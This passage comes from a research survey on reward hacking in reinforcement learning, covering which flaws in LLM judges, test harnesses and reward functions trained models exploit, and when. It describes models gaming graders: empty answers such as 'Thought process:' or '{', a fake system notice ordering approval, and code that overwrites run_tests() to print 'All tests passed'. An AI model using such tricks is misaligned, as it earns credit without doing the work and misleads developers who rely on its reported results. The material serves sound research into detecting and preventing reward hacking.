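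### Nine flawed rewards, five of them hacked

One early study does report how many cases it tested as well as how many failed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed rewards across four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and measured the true reward, which the agents never saw. They also varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulator. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those five the agents' behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

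| Simulator | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalty for harm to health too small | No | No |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
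| Riverraid | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin | Health risk used instead of cost | Yes | No |

The type of flaw seems to matter. Agents hacked four of the five rewards that measured the wrong thing or only part of the right thing, but only one of the four that gave something too little weight.

The clearest example is a motorway where cars join from a side road. The true goal was a short average commute, but the reward was average speed. Small networks merged their car onto the motorway, which briefly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the side road. This raised the average speed because the many cars on the motorway kept moving quickly, but anyone stuck on the side road never finished their commute.

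Larger networks weren't always worse. One Riverraid task rewarded staying alive while shooting as little as possible, while the true goal was the game's ordinary score. The larger networks flew better, survived longer and collected points for passing checkpoints, so both the reward and the score rose.

Pan and colleagues also tested other kinds of capability, each in one environment. When they let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, the flawed reward stayed about the same and the true reward fell. In the COVID simulator, more testing for infections gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

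The count of five out of nine could reasonably be seven if it included two more cases. With the Riverraid reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement, longer training raised the true reward and then lowered it, though the table records no fall. In the shooting task, some agents used a simulator bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing a shot.

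The figure could also be lower. In the insulin case, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. This counts as hacking only because the researchers made cheap treatment the true goal.

Each reward had one deliberate flaw, so five out of nine, or 56%, is both a per-flaw and a per-target rate. It is far above the roughly 1% for software, but the comparison is weak. The researchers designed these flaws to study hacking, and put all of them in the reward itself. Most are also cases of what Ulurmak and Kurban call neglect, rather than tampering. Even if the nine were a random sample, this result would be consistent with a true rate from about 21% to 86%.

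The effect of capability is easier to believe, because the comparison changes the agent and keeps the flaw the same. It fits Krakovna and colleagues' argument that a strong algorithm may find an intricate loophole where a weaker one reaches something closer to the intended solution. But it may not be a general rule, because Rogero reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack more often in 2026.

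The early cases are better evidence of what search can find than of how often it finds it. The Q\*bert network received only the screen's pixels and the score, yet it exploited a bug that the game's developers didn't know about. Developers therefore can't assume that a flaw is safe just because nobody has noticed it. But the other five runs on the same game apparently missed that bug, although it was worth about forty times the previous record.

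## An experiment on which of a judge's flaws training exploits

Nobody knows what share of Q\*bert's bugs training found, because there is no list of the game's bugs. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) started with a list of 14 kinds of worthless answer that can fool AI graders. They measured how often each of seven graders accepted each kind, then trained a small language model to see which kinds it would exploit.

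The graders were language models acting as judges. Developers often use a judge when a simple program can't reliably check an answer. For example, "45°" and "π/4" can be the same angle, but a program that compares text treats them as different. The judge reads the policy's answer and a reference answer, then decides whether they match.

### Answers that fool judges

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. By the end of the run, the policy answered 94% of new questions with "Thought process:" and nothing else. The judge marked about 90% of the policy's empty answers correct.

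Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, similarly found that a policy hacked a judge they had fine-tuned to compare maths answers more accurately. After about 450 training steps, the policy began to answer with a single "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The judge was hacked on all three sets of problems they used it on. They saw no hacking in their five runs with other model judges.

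One of those other judges was the original version of the fine-tuned model. In separate tests it also accepted a lot of nonsense, including about 24% of answers made only of symbols. Huang and colleagues suggested that their policy wasn't strong enough to exploit that judge. Either way, a judge can have flaws that training doesn't exploit, and testing the judge by itself won't show which ones they are.

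### Fourteen exploits at three doses

Lyu and colleagues took 13 of their patterns from Huang's tests and "Thought process:" from Zhao's. The others include "{", "True", "C'est correct", a fake system notice with an order to approve the answer, and a claim that "advanced algorithms" had confirmed it. None of them contains real maths.

They first tried each pattern on each judge with 471 maths problems. One judge, a small maths model, accepted an empty claim of proof on 90% of them, the "advanced algorithms" claim on 61% and the fake notice on 30%. Another judge, xVerify, accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. The largest judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted "{" on 85% and almost nothing else.

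The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that almost never produced any of these patterns on its own. So before RL began, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, with about a quarter replaced by exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. The researchers rotated these percentages across three versions of the policy, so that every pattern had each percentage once. This let them vary how often the policy produced a pattern without changing how often a judge accepted it.

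They also sorted the problems by difficulty. The original policy tried each problem eight times. Problems it solved once or twice went into a hard pool, and those it solved five to seven times went into an easy pool.

Each training run had 300 steps. At each step the policy answered 32 problems eight times each, for 256 responses, and the judge's verdict was the only reward. A separate program checked whether the answers were correct, but its results didn't affect training.

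There were 36 main runs. Twenty-four covered every combination of four judges, two pools and three versions of the policy. Nine used another three judges, which were used only on hard problems. The last three were controls with no planted exploits.

Every ten steps, the researchers tested the policy on 100 problems, twice each. They counted a pattern as exploited if, in two tests in a row, the share of test answers that used it, were wrong and fooled the judge was at least five percentage points above its starting level. They took the first of those two tests as the onset.

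### Why a rare reward counts for more

The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as in the Roman numeral example, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages an answer.

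Suppose the judge gives 1 to accepted answers and 0 to the rest, and accepts a share *q* of a group of eight. An accepted answer is then 1 − *q* above the average, and the standard deviation is √(8*q*(1 − *q*)/7). Dividing the first by the second gives

advantage of an accepted answer = √(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

An accepted answer's advantage is √3.5, or 1.87, when the judge accepts 20% of answers, and √0.47, or 0.69, when it accepts 65%. These acceptance rates are close to those in the experiment, where early in training the judges that could be fooled accepted 19% to 23% of answers on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones. An accepted exploit therefore pushed the policy more than two and a half times as hard on a hard problem as on an easy one. If only one answer in a group of eight is accepted, its advantage is 2.47. If all eight are accepted, the advantage is zero, and the policy learns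 nothing from that group.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls the division by the standard deviation a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the policy, and proposes leaving it out. In a simulation with 6,000 problems, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) found that the division raised those questions' share of the training signal from 14.3% to 17.0%. But the division isn't the main reason that exploits do better on hard problems. Without it, the advantages at 20% and 65% acceptance would be 0.80 and 0.35, which still differ by a factor of 2.3.

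Rejected exploits matter too, because training discourages them. A pattern gains overall only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer in its group. If the judge accepts a pattern with probability *a*, the pattern's average advantage is proportional to

(*a* − *q*) / √(*q*(1 − *q*))

For a pattern accepted 60% of the time, this is +1.0 when *q* is 20% and −0.1 when *q* is 65%. So training strengthens the exploit on hard problems and slightly weakens it on easy ones, where solving the problem earns reward more reliably. This probably explains more of the difference between the pools than the size of a single reward does.

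### Propensity and exposure

Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues call the first rate the policy's propensity. Multiplying it by the judge's acceptance rate and the number of responses per step gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewarded exploits to expect per step at the start of training:

exposure = responses per step × propensity × acceptance rate

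With 256 responses a step, a pattern with a propensity of 4% and an acceptance rate of 60% has an exposure of 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about six rewarded exploits a step. A pattern with a propensity of 0.3% and an acceptance rate of 90% has an exposure of only about 0.7, even though the judge is worse at rejecting it.

The policy exploited the judge in 12 of the main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the judge's highest acceptance rate in only six of the runs and the policy's highest propensity in only two. The 12 runs aren't fully independent, because they started from three fine-tuned policies.

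Exposure also predicted the timing of onset, which came at roughly step 280 divided by the exposure. That is about step 45 for an exposure of six and step 140 for an exposure of two. This is probably because a pattern has to collect a certain number of rewards before it spreads. The winning patterns had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by onset, a range narrow enough that the pattern that collects rewards fastest usually spreads first.

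Exposure had a smaller lead over the acceptance rate alone in predicting whether a pattern would be exploited at all. Across the 24 runs with the first four judges, exposure ranked a random exploited pattern above a random unexploited one 97% of the time, compared with 94% for the acceptance rate alone. Propensity would probably matter more outside the experiment, because the planted doses differed by a factor of only 13, while natural propensities can differ by much more.

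These results help explain what Huang and colleagues saw. Their fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it came from. With the same three starting policies and hard problems, Lyu and colleagues found exploitation in all three runs with the fine-tuned judge and in one of three with the original. Yet the fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's ordinary answers, at 97.9% against 93.3%, so a developer who chose a judge by its accuracy would have picked the one that training exploited more often.

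### Why the policy didn't find the exploits on its own

Before any planting, 19 of the policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if a judge had accepted all of them, the exposure would have been 256 × 19/174,760, or about 0.028 rewarded exploits a step. Over 300 steps, the total would have been about eight across all 14 patterns, while even the quickest exploit to win needed 234. So it isn't surprising that no exploit spread in the three control runs.

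We can't infer much from this about a longer run. At 0.028 rewards per step, 234 rewards would take about 8,400 steps, 28 times the length of the experiment. This estimate is crude because a few early rewards could raise the propensity and make later rewards more frequent, or other updates could erase their effect before the next reward arrived.

More responses per step could have a similar effect. Huang and colleagues collected 8,192 responses a step, or about 3.7 million by step 450. If one response in 9,200 were an exploit, that would include about 400 exploits, which is within the range that the winners needed in the smaller experiment. But their policy was a larger model with its own tendencies, and a single reward may have less effect in a bigger batch.

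The policy also makes a large difference. Zhao and colleagues planted nothing, and their run used 30,000 questions with four answers each. Those 120,000 responses are only about 1.6 times as many as in one of the 300-step runs. At a rate of one exploit per 9,200 responses, their run would have contained about 13, which is probably too few for exploits to become most of the policy's output. Their policy must have produced phrases like "Thought process:" much more often than that, perhaps because it tended to start its answers that way and only had to learn to stop there.

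### The results, counted three ways

Each of the 33 runs with planted exploits tested 14 patterns, which gives 462 pattern-run pairs. Training exploited the pattern in 14 of those pairs, spread over 12 runs, two of which had two exploited patterns.

| What is counted | Exploited | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of a planted pattern and a run | 14 | 462 | 3% |
| Runs on hard problems with planted exploits | 12 | 21 | 57% |
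| Runs on easy problems with planted exploits | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Control runs on hard problems, nothing planted | 0 | 3 | 0% |

The per-flaw rate of 3% is within the range for software vulnerabilities, but the per-target rate on hard problems is 57%. The formula for independent flaws predicts the per-target rate from the per-flaw rate fairly well. On hard problems, training exploited 14 of 294 pairs, or 4.8%. With 14 patterns per run, that predicts at least one exploit in 1 − (1 − 0.048)<sup>14</sup>, or 50%, of runs. The actual share, 57%, was slightly higher, partly because exploits rarely occurred in the same run.

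### Why 3% is too low

In many of the 462 pairs, training had no usable flaw to exploit. The 12 runs on easy problems account for 168 of these pairs. Another 42 come from xVerify's runs on hard problems, because xVerify accepted almost none of the patterns, and 39 come from Qwen3.6, which nearly always rejected 13 of the patterns. Excluding all of these leaves 213 pairs and a per-flaw rate of 6.6%.

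Competition between exploits lowers the rate further. Once one pattern makes up most of the answers in a group, the group's average reward approaches that pattern's acceptance rate. Any pattern that the judge accepts less often then scores below average, so training discourages it. Training might have exploited that pattern if a better one hadn't spread first.

In the main runs, training exploited only patterns with an exposure of at least 1.92. On hard problems, 24 pairs reached that level, and training exploited 14 of them, or 58%. In nine of the other ten, training instead exploited a pattern with higher exposure in the same run. In the last pair, no other pattern had higher exposure, but training still didn't exploit it.

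The 58% makes the cut-off look somewhat better than it is, because 1.92 is the lowest exposure at which exploitation happened. In a fairer test, Lyu and colleagues took the cut-off from the first four judges and applied it to the nine runs with the other three. It correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in eight of the nine.

They also did six runs on hard problems with only two planted patterns each, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Training exploited at least one pattern in all six runs, and exposure correctly predicted which one it would exploit first. In three runs, the second pattern later replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Training exploited nine of the 12 planted patterns, or 75%, but the researchers had set a minimum exposure for these runs, so this is a rate for flaws that were already likely to be exploited.

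As with the Roman numeral tests, the rate would be much lower if every variant of an exploit counted as a separate flaw. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short text entries for ones resembling their known exploits. One result was "Let's do this step by step.", which OpenAI's model GPT-4o accepted as a correct answer to 50% of a set of grade-school maths problems.

### Closing one flaw at a time

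Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the runs on hard problems, adding a rule that rejected one pattern whatever the judge decided. Developers do roughly the same when they notice a hack and patch it.

Exploitation still occurred in all four runs. In two of them, the researchers had blocked the pattern that won the first time. A different pattern won instead, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later. In the remaining two, they had blocked the pattern with the highest acceptance rate, which hadn't won originally, and the same pattern won as before.

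The researchers recorded their predictions before these runs, and exposure correctly predicted three of the four winners. In the remaining case, the fake system notice was predicted to win, but the "advanced algorithms" claim, third by exposure, won instead. The judge accepted the notice on 30% of problems, but it also accepted 26% of the starting policy's answers overall, so the notice was barely better than average and never spread.

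Four runs are very few, but they suggest that patching a single flaw does little for a judge with several.

Replacing the judge with xVerify worked better, and none of those runs had any exploitation. Unlike most of the other judges, xVerify gives its verdict without writing out its reasoning first. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more chances to mislead the judge. When they trained a policy against a larger version of xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reward based on GPT-4o's verdicts throughout training. Judges can also learn to reject whole families of exploits. Zhao and colleagues added 20,000 examples of empty opening sentences to a judge's training data, and its acceptance rate for their ten test patterns fell to near zero, although none of the ten was in the data.

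Lyu and colleagues acknowledge limits to the experiment. They used one small policy, maths problems with whole-number answers, and 14 patterns that were already known. A larger policy might find exploits that their detectors miss. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between the pools. Planted exploits also don't arise the way exploits do in ordinary training, so the 57% figure doesn't estimate how often developers' own runs go wrong.

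### Biases planted in a rubric judge

In a related experiment, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted a flaw in the judge and did not tamper with the policy. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes their test environment, CHERRL. Its judge scores open-ended answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and adds a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer has a certain irrelevant feature. The feature was particular words, a phrase of good wishes, praise of the answer itself, or a fixed layout. Each run had only one deliberate flaw, as in coding experiments with a single planted loophole.

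Wang and colleagues tested the four features on two sets of tasks, one about following instructions and the other about health. The policy, a four-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, or 75% whether counted per flaw or per target. This is much higher than 3%, but here the judge gave the bonus whenever it detected the feature, and the feature had no other planted exploits to compete with.

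Onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Onset here means the step by which both the bonus's addition to the average score and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature had reached minimum thresholds. The researchers tried 12 combinations of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the addition to the score and from 15% to 30% for the share of answers, and used the most common result.

| Tasks | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Onset |
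|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Good wishes | 1.02 | Step 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | Step 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 |
| Health | Fixed layout | not given | No hacking |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | Step 116 |
| Instructions | Fixed layout | 0.86 | Step 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 |
| Instructions | Good wishes | not given | No hacking |

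The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each set of tasks, hacking began earlier for features with higher ratios. Wang and colleagues suggest that when a feature tends to appear in good answers, ordinary training makes both the good answers and the feature more common. If so, a policy's propensity for an exploit can rise while it is learning to do the task properly, and a measurement taken before training will miss that rise.

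Exploits also spread at different speeds after onset, and the fixed layout spread slowest. When the researchers asked the policy to use each feature, it produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. In training, the share of top-scoring answers with the layout took about 140 steps to rise from 20% to 30%, and changing the size of the bonus barely affected how long this took.

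The same explanation fits the two settings without hacking and the unplanted exploits in the maths experiment. Wang and colleagues think the policy rarely wrote good wishes when following instructions and rarely used the fixed layout when answering health questions. They think it might have exploited both flaws with much longer training.

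## Training runs with one planted loophole: when it is found and when it is not

Like Wang and colleagues, researchers who study coding models often plant one flaw per run, such as a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, and check whether the model learns to use it. With only one flaw per run, the per-flaw and per-target rates are the same, so it should be simple to count how often training exploits a known flaw. Models exploit the flaw in every run of some experiments and in no runs of others, depending on the model, the tasks and the kind of loophole.

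### Tests that a model can overwrite

A common version uses programming problems from LeetCode, a website where people practise for job interviews. The prompt says that a function called `run_tests()` will check the solution, but doesn't show it. If the model's answer includes its own function with that name, the grader accepts a pass from that one. So the model can earn full reward for wrong code by adding this:

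```
def run_tests():
    print("All tests passed")
```

An early experiment with this loophole used Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. Before training, only 0.09% of its answers hacked the tests or tried to. Hacking became common after 80 to 100 steps of GRPO. By the end of training, at step 200, about 79% of its answers to new problems passed only because they overwrote the tests. Another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. When the researchers trained the same model without the loophole, it almost never hacked.

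Each step used 256 answers, so 0.09% is about one attempt every four steps, or an exposure of at most 0.23. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took over. Their cut-off evidently doesn't apply to other models and tasks.

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied the same loophole in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. They trained each model five times on medium and hard problems, and all ten runs ended in hacking. In the first ten steps, many answers already contained a new test function, but most of these answers failed because the function made real checks that the model's own code couldn't pass. Some of these may have been honest attempts to write tests. The models then mostly stopped writing test functions and tried to solve the problems, with little success. From about step 25 they began to write test functions that only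 printed a message, and these soon dominated.

### When honest work pays

Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because they got so little reward from solving problems. When the researchers switched to easy and medium problems, Phi kept solving them and never went back to hacking. Llama, which solved fewer, still went back to it.

They also tested the idea without changing the problems. At each step, they capped the number of correct answers that counted towards the update, and they lowered the cap from 50 to 10 across runs. In both models, hacking took over sooner when the cap was lower. This is stronger evidence than Lyu and colleagues' comparison of hard and easy problems, because those problems came partly from different sources.

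Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a different kind of loophole. The company, which offers RL training as a service, trained Llama 3.2 1B to write short texts under rules such as "no commas" and "exactly five sentences". A program scored each text against the rules and added a secret bonus if it contained the word "silver". The company then changed how the rules counted towards the score and recorded the point in training at which half of the texts contained the word.

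| How the rules counted | Score on the rules during training | Steps until half the texts said "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| All had to be met at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | Perfect from the start | 47 |
| Meeting any one was enough | Perfect from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

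"Silver" spread fastest where the model couldn't improve its score on the rules, either because they were too hard or because it already met them. If every text in a group gets the same score on the rules, their total scores differ only by the bonus, so the whole update pushes the model towards earning it.

Very easy tasks therefore encouraged this hack, while easier problems stopped Phi from overwriting tests. This is probably because the bonus for "silver" was added to the reward for honest work. Overwriting the tests earns no more than a correct solution, so a model that can already solve the problem gains nothing by it.

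When Prime Intellect tried to block the hack by telling the model to avoid the letter "v", which "silver" contains, hacking got worse. The company says this happened because so many words contain a "v" that the new rule mostly made the honest score harder to raise. It doesn't report repeating these runs, though, and gaps of a few steps in the table could easily be due to chance.

### What moves the onset

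The largest collection of runs is in *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026), from Google Research. It covers 325 runs with the 0.6B and 4B versions of Qwen3, and more than 19 million rollouts. In 305 runs, the model could overwrite the tests. In the other 20, the prompt showed some example tests and asked for the most minimalist code possible, and the grader accepted any code that passed the examples. Models exploited this "lazy" loophole by writing special cases for the examples, as in the Roman numeral task.

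Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. With the same model and the same loophole, they could shift it a long way by changing other parts of the training:

- More rollouts per problem brought it forward. They compared 16, 32 and 64, and a larger number gives each step more chances to include a hack that training can reinforce.
- Starting with the easy problems also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this leaves the hard problems for later, when few honest solutions compete with the hack.
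- Four problem orders that they designed to delay hacking worked well. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four standard orders, so training lasted almost twice as long before hacking dominated.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, mattered too. With the 4B model, a rate a little under half the usual one may have prevented onset altogether.

That last point is an inference, because Deng and colleagues don't say how many of the 325 runs never reached onset. They record the final step as the onset for those runs. To see how well real runs predict one another, they repeatedly split ten runs of each recipe into two groups of five and compared the typical onset in each. For the lower learning rate, the difference was exactly zero, which is very unlikely unless all ten runs had the same recorded onset, presumably the final step. The 325 runs are very good evidence about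 timing, but they can't supply an exploitation rate without a count of the runs that never reached onset.

Across the eight recipes they tested this way, the average error was 23.5%, so the timing in one run is a fairly rough guide to the timing in another, even with identical settings.

A model's hacking rate before training didn't reliably predict onset either. Some policies that hacked more at the start took much longer to reach it. Lyu and colleagues could predict onset from exposure, but they varied the starting rate of each exploit within one small model and kept the rest of the training much the same.

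The starting rate in SimHack also includes attempts that earned no reward, because Deng and colleagues counted an answer as a hack if its test function was defective, even when the code failed that function. By this definition, many of the failed attempts in Wu and Tang's first ten steps would count as hacks, although training was discouraging them.

Another reason is that some hacks transfer between problems more easily than others. At first, most of the answers in the lazy runs that passed only the examples were ordinary wrong solutions, and clear cases of hard-coding were much rarer, but hard-coding later took over. Copying the expected outputs works on any problem with visible examples, whereas a mistaken algorithm that happens to pass usually works on only one problem.

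Deng and colleagues built a simulator that includes this kind of spread. For each problem, it tracks the chance of a correct answer, a hack or any other response, and learns how a reward on one problem changes those chances on the others. After they fitted it to ten runs with the smaller model, it predicted the median onset of hacking in the larger one with an average error of 11.3%, about half the error of an estimate from five real runs.

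### What the model learned before RL

Earlier training can determine whether a model exploits a loophole. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. The puzzle is in one file and the test is in another, and the model can edit both. It can cheat by changing the target to an easier one or by making the test always pass.

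When Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models with RL alone, only Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, a per-target rate of 25%. The other six improved at the puzzle even though the loophole was available.

They then took the models that hadn't cheated and fine-tuned them on 15,599 puzzle solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. They had kept every solution that passed the test, as developers often do, so the cheats stayed in. Fewer than 200 of the examples, about 1.2%, were cheats. In the RL that followed, Qwen2.5-7B went from almost never cheating to cheating on 96% of puzzles, and Qwen3-8B reached similar levels.

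The cheating examples do seem to be the cause. When Khalifa and colleagues removed them and repeated the fine-tuning and RL with Qwen2.5-7B, cheating stayed near zero and the model learned to solve about 78% of the puzzles.

The share of cheats among the examples appears to matter more than their number. Llama 3.2 3B cheated less than 20% of the time after RL when fewer than 200 of 15,599 examples were cheats, but about 80% of the time when 100 of 2,000 were. The examples may also teach a model which method to use. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always disabled the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B, which had seen no examples, always changed the target. These methods arguably exploit two loopholes rather than one.

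Llama 3.1 8B almost never cheated, even after it had seen the examples. But Llama 3.2 3B overwrote its tests in all of Wu and Tang's runs on harder problems, so Llama models are not resistant in general. Qwen models also hack readily in some experiments and hardly at all in others.

### Twenty-six exploits that Qwen was slow to learn

The best-documented case of training that failed to produce hacking comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that wanted hacking models to study. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Some exploits were trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code. In a harder one, the grader computed the expected answers from the same inputs it passed to the model's code, so the code could change the inputs to ones with known answers. Every problem even included a hint, disguised as a log or error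 message, for example.

EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 8B and 14B with many variations of RL, changing the mix of exploits, letting models retry after feedback and adjusting the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. In one typical run, the measure of hacking rose one-fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that small rise came from honest but buggy solutions that passed the weak tests. EleutherAI doesn't give the number of runs, so we can't calculate the share in which models learned to hack.

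The researchers suspect that Qwen 3 models don't easily generalise hacking from one problem to another, and a second experiment supports this. They fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on the 13 others. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B both succeeded on about 35% of the problems. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25%, while Qwen fell below 5%. GPT-OSS 20B may have had a stronger tendency to hack from the start. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) notes that the model often hacks on a set of simple one-turn tasks before any training to do so.

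The design of the problems may matter as much as the model. EleutherAI spread 26 exploits over 750 problems, so each exploit works on about 29 problems, or 4%. In the LeetCode experiments, overwriting the same function works every time. Rewarding a hack on one of EleutherAI's problems strengthens a trick that is useless on nearly all the others, unless the model learns to look for loopholes in general. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by giving Qwen 3 8B the same problems with a single exploit.

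### Graders that make mistakes

Some studies report that RL tolerates unreliable graders well. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each. With a fixed probability, they swapped passes and failures on every test for a whole group of answers. Doing this to 20% of groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point on average, and doing it to 30% lowered it by about two, but both differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 40%, performance dropped substantially.

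A short calculation explains the tolerance. Reversing all the results in a group changes the sign of every advantage *A*. If this happens with probability *p*, the average advantage is

(1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(−*A*) = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

At a 20% error rate, the average update still points in the right direction with 60% of its normal strength. The errors largely cancel out because they are redrawn at random each time. This is very weak evidence about exploitation, because random errors can't be exploited. Plesner and colleagues point out that their artificial errors don't represent a grader with a permanent blind spot. In single runs with real AI judges in place of the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30B judge and 0.704 with a 4B judge, compared with about 0.900 with the tests.

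*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of random and consistent grading mistakes on a model learning to add and subtract decimals. Random mistakes mostly just slowed its learning. When the grader accepted every answer that contained the word "Certainly", the model learned to begin its answers with that word. It still did most of the arithmetic correctly, but it stopped improving because it was already getting full marks. When the accepted word was "python", the model learned to write imitation code with a made-up result, and its accuracy fell to almost zero.

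A consistent mistake can do far more damage than a random one, but it doesn't always. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) examined mistakes that nobody had planted. MBPP's three tests per problem accept a good deal of wrong code, and an extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained three small models for 400 steps, five times each with the original tests and five times each with the extended ones. Zhang had registered the main comparison before collecting the data.

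Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B passed 0.20 percentage points fewer of the new problems when trained with the original tests than when trained with the extended tests, and the real gap is unlikely to be more than 0.75 points. Among the answers that the original tests rewarded, the share that failed the extended tests was essentially flat, at 14.5% early in training and 15.2% late. It was also flat in the Llama model and fell slightly in the DeepSeek model. Zhang then trained new copies of the Llama and DeepSeek models for 800 steps and again saw no growth, although a small rise in the Llama runs could easily have gone undetected.

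Whether this counts as exploitation depends on the definition. Before training, Zhang found that the tests for 77 of the 250 training problems accepted a bad answer from the untrained Qwen model. During training, 46% of the rewarded answers to those problems were bad, compared with 2% for the rest. About half of the bad answers were wrong programs, and most of the others failed because of faults in the extended tests. If exploitation only requires collecting reward for wrong code, training exploited flaws in most of the affected problems from the first step. Zhang did not detect training making this behaviour more common, which another definition would require.

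The wrong programs probably failed to spread because they had little in common. For the problem that produced the most wrong answers over all of training, the 55 confirmed cases were all different programs. None of the three models' rewarded errors showed signs of deliberate hacking, such as hard-coded test answers. A wrong program that passes the tests also earns the same reward as a correct one, so when both appear in a group, the update doesn't favour one over the other. All the passing answers were wrong in only about 12% to 14% of the groups that had at least one.

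### Can a hack be too rare to matter?

Prime Intellect claims that there is no safe level of rarity. It bases this on a simpler experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B wrote stories about an ancient forest and got a bonus for using one hidden word. The company chose a different word for each run, ranging from very rare to very common in such stories.

| Hidden word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
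|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

Even "Tuesday" appeared in nearly half the stories by step 100. Prime Intellect concludes that rarity delays a hack but doesn't prevent it, and that anything the policy has a nonzero chance of producing will eventually become common.

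The lowest rates in the table are rough. All six percentages match whole numbers of stories out of 640, so the figure for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. One in 640 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.004% and 0.9%, and the order of the three rarest words could be wrong.

More importantly, a rate of 0.16% isn't very rare for a training run. Each run included 12,800 stories, so about 20 would have contained "Tuesday" even if training had no effect. A hack with a starting rate of one in a million would have only a 1.3% chance of appearing in a run that long, but a 72% chance in a run 100 times longer, so whether a hack is rare enough to be missed depends on the length of training. Lyu and colleagues' control runs suggest that even a hack that appears a few times may not spread.

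EleutherAI's null result doesn't refute the claim, since its models may have been learning to hack too slowly for it to show before the runs ended. Zhang's results are harder to reconcile with it. Wrong answers made up around 15% of what the tests rewarded, a far larger share than "Tuesday" had at the start, yet that share didn't grow in 400 or 800 steps. MBPP's wrong programs earned no more than correct ones and each was useful for only one problem, whereas a hidden word earns a bonus in any story, on top of the other rewards. Prime Intellect says that hacking can be held back while honest work still offers improvement, so its claim about rarity should carry that condition.

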